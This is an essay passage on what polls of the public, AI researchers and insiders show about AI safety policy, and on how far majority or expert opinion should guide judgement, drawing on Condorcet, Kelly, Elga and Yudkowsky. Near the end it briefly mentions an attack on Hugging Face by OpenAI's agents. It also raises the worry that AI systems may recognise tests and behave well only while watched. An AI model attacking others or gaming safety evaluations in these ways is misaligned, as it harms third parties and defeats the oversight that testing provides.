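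The evidence on effective altruists is weaker still but suggestive. In Denkenberger's poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, 39% wanted AGI never built or paused immediately, compared with 30% of US adults who told Quinnipiac that companies should stop. The forum poll had only 39 votes, so the nine-point difference could easily be chance. On policy, its voters look only slightly stricter than the country as a whole, although people often treat this community as the alarmed end of the debate. Its members probably differ more from the public in how much time they spend thinking about AI.

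| Population | Evidence | Median on the policy ladder |
|---|---|---|
| US adults | Quinnipiac University Poll, four answers on pace and a question on standards | Step 3 |
| US adults | Future of Life Institute, support for a pause until AI is safe | Step 4, if taken literally |
| AI researchers worldwide | Grace and colleagues, preferred rate of progress | Unknown; the median favoured the current speed |
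| US AI experts | Pew's 2024 comparison | Unknown; a majority feared too little regulation |
| Effective Altruism Forum voters | Denkenberger's 39-vote poll | Between steps 3 and 4 |
| AI company employees | The July 2026 letter | Unknown |

Some familiar labels for positions on AI safety seem inconsistent with these figures. Amodei called a pause an extreme position in 2023, but three in ten Americans now choose something close to it from four options, and most support it when asked directly. Step 2, which leaves safety to the companies, sounds moderate to people in San Francisco, but only 9% of Americans oppose making companies meet independent standards.

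### How much AI matters to voters

These majorities are weak evidence of how hard people would push for what they want. In *The Argument*'s poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct but still left it out of their top two.

Among the 27% of voters who called extinction from AI likely, roughly 7% (about 2% of all voters) ranked AI as a leading political issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Expecting extinction apparently makes people hardly any more likely to give AI that priority.

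Jain concludes that almost no one seems too concerned. That goes too far, because a voter allowed two choices may choose the cost of living and health care and still worry about AI. In addition, 38% of adults told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned about human survival. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of "likely". Some voters may have been expressing a general mood, or may think that extinction is too far off, or too far beyond any politician's control, to affect their vote.

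More immediate problems may sway more votes. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them, and that 41% of workers worried about losing work to AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reports that 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. That preference assumes everything else is equal, which is seldom true in an election. Neither party has much of an advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

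### Other countries

Nearly all of this evidence is American, and American opinion is a poor guide to world opinion. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covers 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. An engineer in California who feels surrounded by enthusiasts is out of step with American opinion but might fit in across much of Asia.

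Inexperience with AI doesn't explain the nervousness. About a quarter of Americans use a chatbot every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports a Gallup study in which wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". The pattern compares countries, so it doesn't show that heavy users are more afraid than non-users in the same country. People in rich countries may have more to lose from economic change, or may trust their institutions less.

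These surveys can't be used to work out a world median. Ipsos polls online, and in several poorer countries its respondents are more urban and better educated than the population. Excitement about AI products also doesn't show which policies people want, since a country could be keen on chatbots and strict about superintelligence. *What does the public think about AI?*, a 2025 review that relied mainly on American and British polls, cautions against generalising its findings to other parts of the world. No poll currently supports claims that "humanity" wants a pause or wants to race ahead.

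### Do insiders misjudge public opinion?

If self-centred calibration affects people in the AI debate, insiders should misjudge what the public thinks. Testing this requires comparing their guesses about public opinion with poll results. People often show only that insiders' own opinions differ from the public's, which is easier. DailyAI's *The public would prefer slower AI development, poll reveals* reports that after a 2023 AI Policy Institute poll, Anthropic's Jack Clark remarked on what looked like "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion". Pew's comparison of experts and adults confirms the divergence. But an expert who is excited about AI and knows that most people aren't has not misjudged the public.

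The best study of this kind predates the AI debate and is about politicians. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron used surveys from 2012 and 2014 in which 3,765 state-level politicians estimated their constituents' views on nine issues. Politicians in both parties greatly overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans were further off than Democrats.

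That result only partly fits self-centred calibration. If politicians judged their districts by themselves and their friends, Republicans would overestimate how conservative their voters were and Democrats would underestimate it. In fact both overestimated it, Republicans by more. Broockman and Skovron point to the people politicians hear from. Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact their legislators, so even a legislator whose friends were typical of the district heard from a biased sample of voters.

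The same thing could happen with AI, and the selection formula shows roughly how strong the bias would need to be. In the Gallup survey, supporters of keeping safety rules outnumbered people who would put speed first by about nine to one. A legislator would hear equally from both sides if those who put speed first were about nine times as likely to get in touch. That would be a big imbalance for ordinary constituents, but not for companies with full-time lobbyists.

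A politician who votes against AI rules may still understand voters correctly, however. Only 6% of voters rank AI among their top two issues, so a legislator can know that most constituents want stricter rules and still expect few of them to punish a vote against those rules. Trump's opposition to a slowdown is equally poor evidence that he misjudges the public. He told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", which is an argument about China, and its merit doesn't depend on how well he knows public opinion.

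## What majority opinion can show about the reasonable position

Suppose Daniel, the imaginary engineer who wants to leave safety to the companies, learns from a good poll that 72% of adults in his country want something stricter. He should stop calling himself a centrist. But if he also decides to support step 3 because the median adult does, he still commits the golden-mean fallacy, even though he now knows where the middle is. The poll corrects his belief about what other people think, but it doesn't measure how dangerous AI is.

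Still, the median deserves more attention than the midpoint, which depends on only two positions. In Daniel's country, 72% of adults want at least step 3 and 40% want at least step 4, so a majority would vote to go as far as step 3 and a majority would vote against step 4. The median is therefore the policy majority voting would select, and there is an old mathematical argument that majorities tend to be right.

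### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published an argument about when a majority is likely to be right. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above 50%, and voters' errors are independent of each other, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

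| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 51% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 49% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
| 101 | 58% | 42% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares voters to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. With 1,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time, about 511 should vote correctly, which is 10 more than a majority needs. Luck typically moves the total by about 16 votes, so the majority is wrong fairly often. With 10,001 voters, the expected number of correct votes is about 100 more than a majority needs, and luck typically moves the total by only 50.

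The last column shows that if each voter is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. With 10,001 voters, it is almost always wrong.

Independence is also harder to get than it looks. A secret ballot stops people from copying each other's votes, but they may all have heard the same lying witness. Suppose the evidence everyone shares points the right way 70% of the time, and each voter then has a 60% chance of being right. The other 30% of the time, the evidence is misleading and each voter has only a 40% chance of being right. Overall, each voter is right 54% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority of 1,001 such voters would be right more than 99% of the time. Because they share their evidence, the majority is right only about 70% of the time, and adding a million voters wouldn't help.

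Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call voter independence "notoriously violated". They prove a more modest theorem, in which large groups can be wrong but are still more likely to be right than small groups.

### Does the public know how dangerous AI is?

Most adults have never studied an AI system. They get most of their information about the risk of extinction from the same news stories, the same films and the same few famous scientists, so a hundred million worried people may have little more evidence between them than a thousand do.

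We also don't know whether the average adult would beat a coin toss on a question such as "Is the chance of extinction above 5%?" People who are sensible about most things can do worse than chance on a particular kind of question. They might exaggerate AI's dangers because films have made them vivid, or dismiss them because nothing similar has ever happened. Either tendency would push many people's errors in the same direction. We don't know which is stronger, so we don't know which column of the table applies.

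In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly compares other people's opinions to litmus paper. Red litmus paper is evidence of acid only because the colour depends on whether acid is present. So we should ask whether public opinion would be different if AI were safer. Suppose there is an 80% chance that most people would call AI development too fast if the risk were high, and a 60% chance if it were low. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the risk was high should raise that to 25% after a poll finds that most people do call it too fast. If most people would say "too fast" in either case, perhaps because they fear for their jobs, the poll shouldn't change the estimate.

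### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

A poll about pausing AI combines a question of fact with a question of value. One person might think the chance of extinction is 10% and be willing to accept 1%. Another might think it is 0.5% and be willing to accept 0.1%. Both want a pause, though their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of 20. A third person might agree with the first that the chance is 10% but oppose the pause because they think the risk is worth taking to cure most diseases.

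*Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) asks what level of existential risk, if any, a society should accept in pursuit of advanced AI. Technical skill doesn't settle this. An engineer may know better than a bus driver how likely a system is to escape control, but has no special knowledge of how the driver should weigh her children's lives against better medicine.

The argument for giving the public authority here is that everyone would bear the risk. *The Right to AI* (2025) appeals to the democratic principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and applies it to systems that influence loans and university admissions. The principle applies with more force to the risk of extinction, because nobody can opt out of extinction, whereas a rejected loan applicant can try another bank.

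*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against letting the industry alone set such thresholds, because tolerance for risk varies widely between institutions and countries. Infrastructure damage that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic in a poor one. The paper cites a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds, though a third party could be a regulator or another expert panel rather than the public.

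If people disagree about how much risk to accept and each has an equal say, the median is the level that no majority would vote to change. This argument rests on fairness and doesn't require the median person to know anything about AI. The public's median could therefore have authority over how much risk is acceptable even if it is poor evidence of how much risk there is.

One objection is that a majority can't consent on a minority's behalf. Suppose 60% of people would accept a 2% chance of extinction in return for rapid medical progress. They would also be risking the lives of the other 40%. But giving everyone a veto would let one person block almost anything, and patients may die waiting for new treatments. A country could compromise by requiring a two-thirds majority to accept a grave, irreversible risk. The deciding voter would then be more cautious than the median voter.

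Pollsters also can't interview future people, who may vastly outnumber the living. Philosophers dispute whether extinction would wrong people who never come to exist. Even if it would, their interests don't always favour caution, since anyone who agrees with Bostrom that never building advanced AI would be a tragedy can argue that future people would lose out if it were never built. A poll of adults living in one country today can't represent future people, children, or people in other countries who face the same risk.

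A third difficulty is that consent requires understanding. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues against replacing elections with AI-generated summaries of what citizens want, because people can't commit themselves to rules they don't understand, and they need a way to contest a decision and hold someone accountable for it. Polls have similar defects. A person who spends 20 seconds on a pollster's question hasn't agreed to a 2% chance of death, and a poll gives people no one to hold accountable. Many people may also be too overloaded to think about remote dangers, a condition that *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload* calls "existential fatigue".

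If people are poorly informed, that is a reason to inform them rather than hand the decision to companies that would profit from it. A government could give a random sample of citizens several days with the evidence and with experts who disagree, then ask how much risk they would accept. Discussion makes people's judgements less independent but gives each person more information. If their answers changed a great deal, the later answers would be the better guide to policy, though elected legislators would still have to make the decision and be accountable for it.

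### Which experts should people trust?

For the factual question, deferring to experts seems more promising than deferring to the public. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher Adam Elga gives the example of a weather forecaster. If she puts the chance of rain at 60%, so does he. But he wouldn't follow her if she predicted a rain of eggplants, and even a good forecaster doesn't deserve complete trust. AI researchers have no comparable record of predicting extinctions, so it is much harder to know how far to trust them.

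It isn't clear which average of the survey answers a person should adopt. The median estimate of the risk in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high estimates. The choice hardly matters if the most risk a society will accept is 1%, since both figures are above that, but it decides the policy if the limit is 10%, which falls between them.

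Another problem is who counts as an expert. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many skilled machine-learning researchers had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least about these ideas were the least concerned about catastrophe. They might worry more if they knew more, or it may be that people who already worry are the ones who learn about safety, just as most people who have studied astrology for decades believe in it.

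Selection alone could produce a large difference in opinion between safety researchers and AI company staff. Suppose 20% of computing students think AI could well cause extinction, and these students are nine times as likely as other students to become safety researchers. They would make up 69% of new safety researchers before any of them had done any research. If they were also a third as likely as other students to join an AI company, they would make up 8% of new company staff.

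A survey at a Harvard event shows how lopsided opinion can be in a self-selected group. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience's median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% for the AI researchers. The question was adapted from the researchers' survey, but different wording and two more years of AI progress may explain part of the gap. The audience's opinion is not representative of informed citizens, and a field that recruits people by their interest in a danger has some of the same bias. Separating what researchers have learned from what they already believed would require surveying them before they entered the field and again some years later.

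Famous experts disagree as much as anyone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes Field's finding that experts fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. A layperson can't defer to both camps, and counting their members may not help. Kelly recounts what the philosopher G.A. Cohen noticed about a technical dispute in philosophy. Nearly all philosophers of Cohen's generation who had trained at Oxford thought it was important to distinguish truths that hold purely because of what words mean from other truths, while most who had trained at Harvard rejected the distinction, and Cohen couldn't believe that was an accident.

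Kelly concludes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". If students believe something because their teacher does, their agreement adds nothing to the teacher's opinion. Agreement among fifty safety researchers who learned the subject from the same few essays, or among fifty engineers trained in the same laboratory, may likewise add little to the opinions of the people they learned from. It is more useful to find the step in the argument where the two camps disagree, such as whether AI systems will pursue goals of their own, and look for evidence about that.

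These difficulties also weaken the case for letting experts govern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Estlund grants that some citizens are more competent than others but rejects rule by the competent, because nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt. The people left out could fairly object to being ruled by those chosen.

### When equally capable people disagree

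It is natural to defer to someone who knows more, but harder to know what to do when the other person seems exactly as capable as you are. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Christensen thinks they should regard the two answers as about equally likely.

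This is the equal-weight view, which Elga defends with the example of a horse race. You think horse A won, and a friend whose eyesight and judgement you trust as much as your own thinks horse B did. Suppose you could reasonably be 70% confident that you were right. After 100 such disagreements, you would expect to have been right about 70 times and your friend about 30. You would then conclude that you were the better judge without ever having checked a result, which Elga considers absurd.

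One objection to equal weight is that it would leave nobody with any convictions. If your thoughtful friends were divided over a pause, you would have to be undecided too, and you could form your opinions just by polling people. Elga replies that people seldom regard their political opponents as equally likely to be right. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, but they also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Since Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of those questions, she has no reason to expect Beth to be right about abortion.

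That reply lets people keep their convictions, but it brings them very close to self-centred calibration. Daniel would treat his colleagues as his equals and discount Ruth, the protest organiser, because he thinks she is wrong about jobs, corporate power and how AI works. Ruth would discount him for the same reason. Each would give equal weight mainly to people who already agree with them. Elga answers that people should still listen to opposing arguments, and that few people agree with their own side about everything, so his view requires far more deference than most people show.

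The equal-weight view also faces a problem when applied to itself, because capable philosophers reject it. *How to disagree about how to disagree* (Elga, 2010) concedes that a view that always recommends giving ground can give incoherent advice when the dispute is about how to respond to disagreement. Elga defends giving ground on many subjects, but not on that one.

Kelly thinks the equal-weight view neglects the evidence people disagree about. Suppose two people with the same evidence put the chance of something at 20% and 80%. On the equal-weight view, both should move to 50%, even if the evidence strongly supports 20% and the second person has misread it. Or suppose the evidence supports 30%, but two people misread it as 70% and 90%, then split the difference and settle on 80%. On the equal-weight view, their new estimate is reasonable, although neither had a good reason for a number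 that high. Two alarmed researchers or two enthusiastic founders could easily make this mistake.

Kelly still thinks people should take disagreement into account. He imagines a mathematician who shows a valid proof to one colleague after another, and each independently rejects it. She should become less certain of the proof, because she knows that she can make mistakes and that her colleagues are good at finding them. On Kelly's view, a reasonable belief depends on both the original evidence and how other capable people have read it. The more people who reached their opinions independently, the more those opinions should count.

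This account seems better, though it is harder to follow in practice. Someone who has misread the evidence usually feels as confident as someone who has read it correctly, and each will be tempted to think that the other should change position.

### The case against modesty

*In defence of epistemic modesty* goes further than Elga, arguing that a person should usually pay little attention to which view they find most persuasive and follow an idealised consensus of experts instead. Yudkowsky calls this sort of position "modest epistemology" and rejects it.

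One of his objections is that most people believe in God, so an atheist who trusted everyone's judgement equally would have to become fairly confident that God exists. The atheist could defer only to scientists, but a believer could as easily defer only to priests. Choosing whose opinion counts requires the independent judgement that modesty was supposed to replace. The same difficulty arises with AI, because a person who defers to safety researchers will end up with a very different estimate from one who defers to researchers who publish machine-learning papers.

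Yudkowsky also objects to ignoring what a person knows about their own case. Many dreaming people believe they are awake. If a third of the people who believe they are awake are dreaming, a strictly modest person should be only 67% sure of being awake, however clear their surroundings. Yudkowsky thinks people should use everything they know, including whatever sets them apart from the average person who makes the same claim.

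He objects to unearned deference, but he does defer to some people. He once spent about two months helping to write a lesson on sunk costs (money or effort that people can't get back), although his colleague Anna Salamon had advised improvising one to see what happened. The lesson failed, and he became more hesitant to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons.

Everyone can find a reason to ignore the experts. Yudkowsky himself warns of this danger in *Living in an inadequate world*, where he writes that a sloppy thinker will always manage to dismiss physicists as part of a broken academic system. One reader suggested that he test his approach in a forecasting tournament, where combined forecasts usually beat almost every individual. A tournament would fairly test his judgement on questions whose answers become known, but it wouldn't show whom to trust about extinction.

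A practical compromise is to keep two estimates. *In defence of epistemic modesty* gives the example of someone who would put a probability at 80% on their own reading of the evidence, but at 60% after allowing for the views of others. It recommends reporting the first figure in public, because if everyone reported the second, people would count the same opinions several times. People who estimate the risk of extinction rarely say which kind of figure they are giving. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts Hinton at about 50%, while Axios gave his figure as 10% to 20%, and a reader can't tell from the numbers whether he changed his mind, answered a different question or adjusted for his colleagues' views.

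### What Daniel and Ruth should do

Someone who learns that their view is far from the median has a reason to check their evidence. They can ask whether the people who disagree know something they don't, whether they have heard the best case for the other side from someone who believes it, and whether the disagreement is about facts or about how much risk to accept. Someone who has already done this carefully may have nothing to change.

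Daniel supports step 2 because he thinks companies test their systems at least as well as a regulator would, so a law would add delay without adding safety. When he checks this belief, he finds that he got it almost entirely from colleagues and had given little thought to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He now estimates that compulsory outside testing would cut the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1% and delay some new medicines by six months.

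Those numbers did not depend on the poll, which only prompted him to look. If he had found that regulators' tests missed dangers that companies caught, he would have had good reason to stay on step 2 and argue for it.

Daniel would still accept the extra 1% risk to get the medicines sooner. But he would be accepting it for everybody, and 72% of adults want at least the testing law. Their answers don't prove what they would choose if someone explained the trade to them, so a poll that described both the risk and the delay would be better evidence. Until there is one, he has little basis for assuming they would side with him, and he moves to step 3.

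Ruth supports a pause, which is step 4, while 60% of adults want something looser. She thinks AI systems may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. She reads the strongest replies she can find, talks to two engineers who disagree with her, and still thinks the tests are too easy to fool. She has no reason to move to step 3 just because the median adult is there. But she has to stop telling reporters that most people want a pause, and explain to those who would settle for testing why a system that passes might still be dangerous.
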